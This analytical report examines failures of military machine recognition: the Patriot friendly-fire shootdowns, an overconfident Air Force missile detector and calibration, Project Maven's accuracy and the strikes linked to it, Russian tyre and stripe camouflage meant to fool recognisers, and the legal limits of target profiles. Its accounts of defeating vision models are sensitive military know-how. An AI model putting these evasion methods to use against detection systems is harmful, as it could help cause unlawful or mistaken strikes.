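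The accounts differ on what the radar had detected. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, says that the software misclassified the lead aircraft of a pair as a ballistic missile heading for the area the battery was defending. Hawley says that the software had not mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. In his account, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and the interceptor's seeker found the aircraft while searching for the missile. His 2007 report had said, like CNA, that the system misclassified the aircraft. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the public summary of the official investigation did not explain the misidentification. If Hawley's later version is right, the software classified an artefact of its own radar as a missile, which is a more extreme failure than mistaking a jet for one.

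Information that could have corrected the error was more readily available than in the Tornado case. An E-3 airborne radar aircraft was tracking both F/A-18s and had reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown, and did not match its tracks to the E-3's. The "unknown" label probably referred to whose aircraft they were, and it did not protect White once the system had reported a ballistic missile. CNA also faults the operator, who had not been monitoring the available information and did not examine the track before giving the order.

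### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board put at 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to cause deaths. Two mistaken shots are few compared with 41,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units.

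The Board described Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software as "a poor match to the conditions" of the war. A largely automatic system whose operators trusted it would have suited a heavy missile attack. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. An object approaching Safeguard at high speed was very probably a warhead. Patriot used Safeguard's engagement logic in lower airspace, which is full of aircraft, so that assumption no longer held.

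### Operator trust and the training explanation

Hawley is an engineering psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's review of how its crews performed in 2003. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its position with the Gulf War of 1991 because ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual control, and Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds persuaded it to trust the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this trust, but it had no effect. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

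Between the two wars, the Army reduced the experience and training of its crews. Hawley summarises the resulting culture as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training in "rote drills" rather than judgement. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills that control officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

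One could argue from this evidence that procedure and training were the main cause and the classification criteria were secondary. The RAF board's findings partly support this, since it listed firing doctrine and training among the contributory factors and thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. US Central Command's inquiry into the loss of the F/A-18 found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures.

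The argument has a serious weakness in the Tornado case. Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. FlightGlobal called the operators newly trained, but the RAF board called them fully trained. The board criticised their training for covering generic threats, with too little on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew had therefore learned to expect the same worldwide range of missiles that the criteria described.

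The failures of training and classification were connected. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The Hawley review found that developers had not fully corrected the problem and that the information never reached training or operating procedures. Users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Better training would largely have meant telling crews when not to trust the classifier. Even though his field is human performance, Hawley warns against putting too much blame on operators who did what the Army had taught them.

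The case for human error is stronger for the F/A-18, since the E-3 had reported the aircraft as friendly and the operator did not check. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias. The interface also deserves some of the blame, because it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

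The RAF board did not rank its eight contributory factors, and its findings do not support a firm ranking. A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado's loss, a short delay before firing probably would have, and narrower criteria or a proper data link might have. The criteria and the failed transponder together caused the system to classify the Tornado as a missile, while the training, the doctrine and the battery's isolation removed the chances of catching the error. Better training could have made the crew more likely to notice it, but would not have stopped the software from making the same error at another battery.

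### Changes after 2003

The first change came after a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the war. The Air Force accepted the risk of missing incoming missiles to rule out further false alarms, but Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

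The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF after take-off by exchanging a query and reply with a control authority, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The RAF planned to fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, sharing data better between air defence systems, and giving Patriot operators more control. Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. The Army, which had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone, then rewrote much of the software and tested a new coordination centre at battalion level. Soldiers trained for the operational test from autumn 2005 through summer 2006. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions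 that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The units were poorly trained, so the results cannot be used to distinguish software errors from the crews' failures to catch them.

Hawley later described some lasting improvement. The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became expert. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

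Identification equipment remains a weak point elsewhere too. On 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was accompanying and narrowly missed another, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had repeatedly lost its data link and had several kinds of IFF fault. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

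## An Air Force missile detector and Project Maven under new conditions

A recogniser that learns from images usually reports its confidence, and a low figure can warn an operator to look again. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experiment in which the software reported high confidence even though most of its answers were wrong.

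### The missile detector

The software was an experimental program for finding surface-to-surface missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report of Simpson's remarks, it at first performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data, although its confidence was 90%.

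Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and he did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic detection. The report also quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who calls such software brittle, meaning unable to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Software becomes brittle when its training images come mostly from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but an air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle. Researchers therefore increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have.

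The public account leaves out almost everything needed to judge the size of the failure, including the number of images, the sensors used and how the Air Force scored the answers. The 25% could be the share of missiles that the program found or the share of its detections that were missiles. If the test contained only twelve missiles, 25% would be three of them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the project can tell which change caused the failure. Shaya's laboratory tests of angle gaps found similar falls in accuracy under much better controls, but he reported no confidence figures. Simpson's remarks do cover confidence, but they are weaker evidence.

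### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Take 100 detections, each stated at 90%. If the detector is perfectly calibrated, 90 of them are right. On Simpson's figures, and assuming the 90% applied to each detection, about 25 were right. As a formula, a recogniser is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(answer is correct, given stated confidence p) = p

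Calibration differs from accuracy. A detector that was right 25% of the time and reported 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, and its operator would know to check every detection. The Air Force program was just as inaccurate, but an operator who reviewed only detections with confidence below 80% might have reviewed hardly any of its mistakes.

Engineers measure calibration by grouping a recogniser's answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are correct. If the confidence is too high, a common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number before the softmax step. In the earlier example, the scores for tank, personnel carrier and howitzer were 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and the tank received 73%. Dividing the scores by 2 gives 1.0, 0.25 and 0.05, which lowers the tank's share to 54% but leaves the ranking unchanged. Engineers choose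 the divisor that makes confidence match accuracy on images held back from training.

Those held-back images normally come from the same sensors and places as the training images, so the correction holds only for those sensors and places. A stated 90% means that answers with similar scores were right nine times out of ten in that collection. When the view changes, a missile may get a different score, and a pipe or lorry trailer may get the score that missiles used to get, but the software still converts that score to 90%.

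A detector's stated confidence can become wrong even if missiles look the same as before. Suppose a detector marks 90% of the missiles it examines and 10% of the other objects. If there are 10 missiles among 20 candidates, it marks 9 missiles and 1 other object, so 90% of its detections are right. If a wider view puts the same 10 missiles among 280 candidates, it marks 9 missiles and 27 other objects, so only 25% of its detections are right. Its error rates for missiles and for other objects are unchanged, but the stated 90% is now wrong because false candidates are more common. These numbers are invented to match Simpson's two percentages, and nothing he said shows that this is what happened.

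A test on mixed data can also hide the problem. Suppose a detector reports 90% confidence on each of 900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. If it gets 97% of the familiar images and 25% of the unfamiliar ones right, it is correct 898 times out of 1,000, and its calibration looks almost perfect. To find the fault, testers would have to score the unfamiliar images separately, which requires true labels for the kind of images that armed forces have least of.

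### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, which began in 2017, is the Pentagon's main programme for applying machine learning to surveillance imagery. Google was an early contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took its place. Maven's computer vision models detect people, vehicles and other objects in images and video. Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, combines those detections with radar, satellite and text data on one display. People decide what to strike, so Maven is an advisory system like SAIP, but at a far larger scale.

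In 2024, Bloomberg reported that human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven.

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gave figures for unfamiliar places in her book *Project Maven* (2026). *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises a news article on the book's findings, the first generation of models scored below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

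The fall in the Philippines looks like a field version of the MSTAR background problem, in which a network relies partly on the ground around the object. The turretless tanks are a change of configuration, like the fuel drums on SAIP's T-72. Both explanations are guesses, since the sensors and the flying height may also have changed. The percentages are also hard to compare, because "success", "identification" and "detection accuracy" may each mean something different. None of the figures comes with a count of false alarms, and a detector that finds 70% of the people in a video is useful if it marks ten other things by mistake but nearly useless if it marks ten thousand. There is also no published score for human analysts in jungle or snow, and they may do worse there too.

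Adapting Maven to a new place takes a lot of work, because training a single algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images. Until that work is complete, operators need to know that accuracy has dropped. The published Maven figures don't include the software's confidence scores, so it is unclear whether the scores operators saw in the Philippines reflected its 30% accuracy there.

Much more is known about how widely US forces used Maven in 2025 and 2026 than about how well it worked. The Wire China reports that every US military command now has the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that it supported almost all of the 13,500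 US strikes in that war. None of these sources gives an accuracy figure. In an interview with Manson published by the Carnegie Endowment, the host, Jon Bateman, complained that the government would not tell the public whether such systems "work at all".

Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her Maven's errors could be controlled fairly well, and she thought this claim needed continual testing. A dispute over a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how little outsiders can check. Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk* reports that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review described old intelligence, out-of-date images and too much reliance on Maven to Bloomberg. The Pentagon says it is still investigating, and Palantir's chief technology officer has called the account inaccurate. Even if the officials are right, overreliance is a fault in how people used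 Maven's output, and it doesn't show how often that output was wrong.

### Two strikes linked to Maven

Manson's book also disclosed Maven's part in a 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

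On this account, Maven correctly marked a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. But the important question was who was inside, and a better vehicle detector would not have shown this.

In the second case, US forces carried out 85 strikes on Iran-aligned armed groups in Iraq and Syria on one night in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, and the Defense Department later acknowledged his death. But the military said it could not tell whether anyone had used AI for that strike, according to *Проект Maven*, a report by the Latvian site Press.lv. Newswav's *AI, a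 dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes Moore as saying that the software had become "exceptionally critical to our function".

### The Airwars analysis of Somalia

If the military cannot trace the software's part in one strike, outsiders have to look for patterns across many. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Airwars and The Intercept, November 2026) does this for Somalia by comparing the two years before Maven arrived there with the two years after. Manson dates the arrival to December 2017.

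| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Before Maven there were 0.39 recorded civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the increase in strikes, and about 19 reflect the rise in deaths per strike to 0.52.

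The evidence that strikes became more dangerous for civilians is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, and if the risk had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be chance, and it is what one would expect from a programme meant to find more targets faster.

A change in the rules could also explain this. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. Under President Obama, US forces could generally target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that the new directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies before strikes. The Intercept names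 this change as another cause, along with approval of strikes lower down the chain of command and wider use of private contractors.

The directive came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines some fifteen months of stricter rules with nine of looser ones. Comparing only the last nine months with the period after December 2017 would keep the directive the same, but it would leave few strikes to count, and the published totals do not allow it.

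The underlying counts are also open to dispute. Airwars builds its record from US military statements, local and international news, photographs, social media and military documents that journalists obtained through records requests (The Intercept, 2020). It then grades each report of harm. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary page, estimates at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that US forces confirmed or that Airwars graded "Fair". The two minimums in the 2026 analysis total 104 over four years, so that analysis probably includes weaker reports or later revisions. US forces had confirmed five deaths in the whole campaign.

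New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria risk crediting the United States with strikes by other countries. In 2017, General Townsend, who then commanded the coalition in Iraq and Syria and later led US Africa Command, wrote that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact" and that his command assessed every allegation in detail, according to Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. Such errors would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one period than in the other.

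The Intercept acknowledges that nobody can currently establish the software's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and says there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Somalia is also a poor test of Maven under new conditions, because the programme first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. The Intercept does not say that the accuracy figures below 30% apply to Somalia.

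The article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and that US forces could now win wars in a "responsible, precise" way. The quoted reply contains no accuracy figures.

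## Altered aircraft and improvised vehicles in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, armies keep changing how their equipment looks. Most of these changes protect crews against explosions, but Russia appears to have made some of them to mislead recognition software. Satellite images and battlefield video document the changes well, but there is little evidence of how they affect the software.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

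In late August 2023, satellites photographed Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, with strange coverings on top. Sharper images showed they were tyres. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, The War Zone, the defence news site that first spotted the coverings, counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with them. The practice spread to other aircraft and bases. DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported that by October 2024 Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

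The War Zone inferred the purpose of the tyres from their timing. They appeared around the time that Ukraine first used a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, on 23 August 2023, and had not appeared after earlier, repeated drone attacks on Engels-2. A Ukrainian official told the site that this missile flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to search for an object that matches a stored image. Missiles of this kind generally abort if they find no match, so a covering that broke up a bomber's heat outline could save it. The missile's range of about 250 miles was still too short to reach Engels-2 without modification, so on this reading the tyres were a precaution.

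Others explain the tyres differently. Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones* reports that a NATO official told CNN the alliance believed they were a protection against drones. A drone manufacturer quoted there thought tyres might reduce an aircraft's heat signature but that infrared cameras would still see it. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* quotes the Russian military blogger Fighterbomber, who described a nationwide campaign to protect aircraft that had no shelters. These explanations are compatible, since a commander short of hangars might hope that tyres would do several things.

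A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) said the US military had confirmed the site's theory. It cited Schuyler Moore, the Central Command official who had disclosed Maven's part in the February 2024 strikes. Her claim was narrower, according to the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She called it a "classic unclassified example" that when someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In that passage she did not mention Russia or any particular model, test or error rate. Her command worked with such models, so the remark is fair evidence that tyres can confuse some of them. It is weak evidence that they confuse Neptune, which matches infrared images, and weaker still about what Russian commanders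 intended.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) tested small patterns added digitally to overhead images of planes. Patterns optimised to mislead a neural network could hide a whole plane, but random-noise patches of similar size had much less effect. The tyres were not optimised to mislead a network, so their effect may be closer to that of the random noise, although real tyres also have depth and hold heat.

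Strange coverings can also attract attention. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, studied patterns that hide buses, cars, trucks and vans from detectors, and found the patterns on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles. People looking at satellite images easily found the tyre-covered bombers. Ground crews also have to remove the tyres before each flight, and the tyres would feed any fire.

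### Cages and sheds on tanks

Tanks have changed shape far more than aircraft. Metal cages began to appear over turrets shortly before the 2022 invasion, and crews made them larger and more elaborate as small attack drones multiplied. The War Zone's *Bizarre Turtle Tank Appears In Ukraine With Shell Covering It Nearly Completely* describes a Russian tank that appeared in April 2024 with a mine plough in front and a shell that hid almost all of it. Soldiers on both sides called these shells "sheds".

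Crews reportedly add improvised armour for physical protection. The South China Morning Post describes it as a last-ditch defence against artillery, missiles and especially drones. According to The Armourer's Bench's *Turtle Tank*, crews use the shells to get through minefields and drone attacks, and sometimes to deliver troops. Neither account mentions recognition software, so any effect on it is an inference and would probably be a side effect.

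The inference is reasonable. Fuel drums alone made SAIP miss some images of a T-72, and a shed changes much more of a tank's outline than drums do. But SAIP worked from radar images, while most drones carry cameras, so the old test cannot be used to estimate an error rate for sheds.

Sheds are also difficult to add to a target library because crews build them from whatever sheet metal they can find. The Armourer's Bench's *Is The Tide Turning Against The Turtle Tanks?* describes a wreck that seems to have had an older cage inside its shell. Training a network on a hundred pictures of one such vehicle may do little to help it recognise the next. A drone pilot can work out without pictures that a metal shed crossing a field behind a mine plough is military. The plough also shows that the vehicle is clearing the way for others, so the pilot will probably target it first.

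### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from lorries parked nearby. The agency's statement, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, claims that the drones hit 41 aircraft at four bases. In *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the defence intelligence company Janes matched the video with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. An attack on a fifth base failed when munitions exploded on the way.

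The BBC's *How satellite images show scale of Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers* points out that many of the aircraft in the footage were covered in tyres. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) reports that drones landed on two A-50 radar aircraft at Ivanovo, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. The tyres did not stop the attack, but they can only have failed to confuse software if software was recognising the aircraft.

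People did much of the work in the Spider's Web strikes, although early headlines credited artificial intelligence. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said its best drone operators had gathered at a control point to carry out the plan. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that they flew the drones from outside Russia using Russian mobile phone networks, and that autopilot software compensated for the signal delay.

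| Task | Who or what did it | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the drone stable | Autopilot software | CSIS |
| Flying to the base | Pilots, with software able to follow preset waypoints | Control footage that Janes examined |
| Choosing an aircraft and making the final approach | Probably pilots | Judgement of Janes |
| Continuing after losing the signal | Software following a planned route, on some drones | Statement of the Security Service of Ukraine |
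| Setting off the warhead | Automatic on contact with the target | Statement of the Security Service of Ukraine |
| Recognising aircraft | Possibly software assisting the pilots | Inference by CSIS |

The Security Service said the drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence and followed a route planned in advance. Software can follow such a route without recognising anything at its destination, and the statement is too short to establish whether the drones also identified aircraft.

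The story about museum aircraft is thinly sourced. On the day of the attack, an outlet called Clash Report claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence had scanned Russian bombers the year before and trained AI to recognise them and dive on them automatically. Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* repeated the claim. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* also cited Clash Report and placed the aircraft at the bomber museum in Poltava. Clash Report credited military intelligence, but a different agency, the Security Service, ran the operation.

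Kateryna Bondar of CSIS thinks the museum aircraft probably supplied training data for software that helped the pilots, but she acknowledges that there is no public confirmation of autonomous AI strikes. The trade site Unmanned Airspace was more sceptical and gave the credit to control over the mobile network.

If the software did recognise bombers, the conditions suited a narrow library. The targets were a few types of aircraft parked at known bases. Ukraine planned the operation for 18 months and had retired examples of the bombers to photograph from every side. Factories stopped building the Tu-95 and Tu-22M decades ago, so new versions were unlikely to appear. Almost any large aircraft at those bases was military, so the closed-world assumption was close to true there. Ukraine had used software in a similarly narrow way before. In RUSI's *Ukraine's AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt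 Russia's energy industry* (2024), the analyst Noah Sylvia describes models that developers train to identify one target and the terrain on the way to it.

The tyres placed on the bombers were the one obvious difference from museum aircraft, since a museum has no reason to put them there. The published video is not enough to determine whether software could recognise the bombers despite the tyres. The Security Service edited it from footage of drones that reached an aircraft, each clip ends before the explosion, and a pilot may have been steering throughout. Any drones that failed to recognise a bomber would not appear in it.

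### Machine vision at the front line

In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, Stepanenko (2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. By then many drones had machine vision, which let them store an image of a target and keep homing on it even if the target moved or the radio link failed. But a person usually still had to pick the target, and people had to modify or retrain the software before it could work in new or complex surroundings.

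The software made mistakes even when a target had already been chosen. Video published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years told reporters in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". His drones had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies put more effort into drones that a pilot controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed.

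If tyres on a bomber cause a Neptune missile to find no match and abort, the bomber stays intact and nobody else is harmed. But a drone like the Lancet that loses its target and flies on will hit something, and in a town that could be a house. Nobody can tell from one video why the Lancet turned away, so the video illustrates the danger but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Some drones may already operate without a pilot's approval. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a Russian drone, flying in test groups of two to six, that reportedly detected, classified and selected its own targets. If that is accurate, the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, and no person would be watching to notice an unfamiliar object ahead.

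### The retraining cycle

When a vehicle's appearance changes, someone has to notice, collect and label images of the new version, retrain the model and send it back to the units that use it. Moore said that a model might get an update only twice a year, and that users had no way to tell its developers that the enemy had begun covering things with tarpaulins or using other vehicles. If adapting to tyres took six months, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day.

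A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the enemy changes a vehicle's appearance every T days and abandons the old one, and retraining takes R days. The model is then up to date for this share of the time:

(T − R) ÷ T, or zero if R is longer than T

If changes come once a year and retraining takes six months, the model is up to date half the time. Gregory Allen, who chaired the CSIS discussion, cited Bondar's view that Russian tactics change every week. At that pace, a model that takes three days to retrain is up to date 57% of the time, and one that takes six months is never up to date. The formula exaggerates the effect of delay because real models degrade gradually and old configurations stay in use, but shortening the retraining time R would clearly help a great deal.

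Ukraine has an advantage in collecting the images. Its Delta system gathers data from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units. A connected tool, Vezha, analyses battlefield video with target-recognition software called Avengers. Stepanenko thinks such a store could help Ukraine train its drones, and that Russia would have to build something comparable.

US Central Command tried to shorten the cycle by letting users retrain the models themselves. For an exercise planned for October 2024, it chose five products from about 100 submissions and gave them to five groups of users, who would have to work without the developers' help. Moore presented the idea as a hypothesis and said it might be wrong. The users were mainly to grade how easy the products were to use, rather than how well a model recognised vehicles after an analyst had retrained it.

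Even with quick retraining, the best disguises will be missing from the training set, because pictures of a new disguise come from occasions when somebody saw through it. A network retrained on bombers with tyres might also learn to rely on the tyres, much as networks trained on MSTAR learned to rely on the grass. Testers could catch that with controls like Shaya's, but weekly updates leave little time to test each new version.

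### Novelty as a strategy

An enemy who knows that a recogniser is in use has good reason to make his vehicles look unlike those it was trained on. He can do this with materials as cheap as old tyres, while the other side has to find and label thousands of images to retrain it.

An enemy that alters its aircraft can also make a recogniser's test score misleading. Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of ordinary bombers but only 30% of altered ones, and 2% of the bombers in its test are altered. Its overall score is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 94%. If the enemy then alters every bomber, the recogniser will find only 30% of them. These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever an opponent can make a rare condition common. Weather and terrain can also reduce a recogniser's accuracy, but an opponent can deliberately create the conditions it handles worst.

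Novelty can produce false alarms as well as missed targets. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to real aircraft, and a submarine silhouette with a false superstructure at a naval base. The War Zone thinks they are meant to draw missiles away from real targets. But crude decoys may not work for long. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an opponent with advanced algorithms would quickly discount an inflatable F-35.

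In the newest example, from July 2026, Russian military trucks were painted with stripes like those that broke up the outlines of warships in the First World War. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), the purpose is to stop AI models from recognising the trucks. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory thinks this could work because striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, but he gives no test results. A pilot watching the video would still see a truck, so the stripes help only where software does some of the recognising, as it reportedly did in that month's autonomous attacks on fuel stations.

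## Civilian objects and activity that match a military signature

A recogniser can correctly identify an object's type, such as lorry or T-72, without establishing its status, which is whether the law of war permits an attack on it at that moment. Status depends on facts that often don't appear in an image.

### Article 52(2) and what a sensor can measure

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, sets the legal test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The Conventions mention military objectives without defining them, according to the chapter *Legitimate Military Objectives*.

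Nature refers to objects that are inherently military, like a tank or a bunker. Location covers objects that are militarily important because of where they are, such as a bridge on a supply route. Use is an object's current function, and purpose is what someone intends to do with it. A school becomes a military objective by use when soldiers turn it into a barracks, and it can stop being one when they leave.

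A sensor measures shape, heat, reflections and position. These measurements are often enough to infer an object's nature, and they show its location, but whether a bridge's location matters militarily depends on plans that no sensor can detect. Purpose is an intention, which a sensor can't measure. Use is occasionally visible, as when a lorry fires rockets, but it usually depends on who is inside a vehicle or what it carries. Even an object that is clearly military by nature is a military objective only if attacking it would bring a military advantage, and destroying a tank in a museum would rarely do so.

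An autonomous weapon can apply this test only through conditions it can measure. In *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, Moyes (2019), director of the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, defines a weapon's target profile as the conditions under which it will apply force. He describes such profiles as a simplification of reality. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argues that generalised profiles poorly suit objects that become targets by purpose or use, because their status depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues".

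### How the Sensor Fuzed Weapon picks a vehicle

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a bomb that scatters 40 small warheads, each of which searches for a vehicle on its own. It is an autonomous weapon, since the aircrew chooses only where to drop it. It entered the US Air Force inventory in 1994, according to DARPA's *Sensor-Fuzed Weapon*. The CBU-105 is the version with a guidance kit.

Jenzen-Jones, a weapons researcher, describes how the bomb works. It opens in the air and ejects ten canisters, which descend on parachutes. At a set height each canister drops its parachute, fires a small rocket that makes it spin and climb, and throws off four warheads, which the manufacturer, Textron, calls skeets. Each skeet spins as it falls and scans the ground with a two-band infrared sensor and a laser. If the readings meet its criteria, an explosive charge turns a copper disc into a slug that can pierce armour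 from above. If they don't, the skeet should destroy itself eight seconds after launch or about 15 metres above the ground.

The public descriptions do not give the criteria a skeet uses to identify a target. Its infrared sensor detects heat and its laser can detect something standing above the ground, so it probably responds to a warm object about the size of a vehicle. DARPA mentions "target discrimination software", but nothing in these descriptions suggests that the software can distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's. The design is closer to Phalanx, which tests for a kind of movement, than to SAIP, which has a library of named vehicles.

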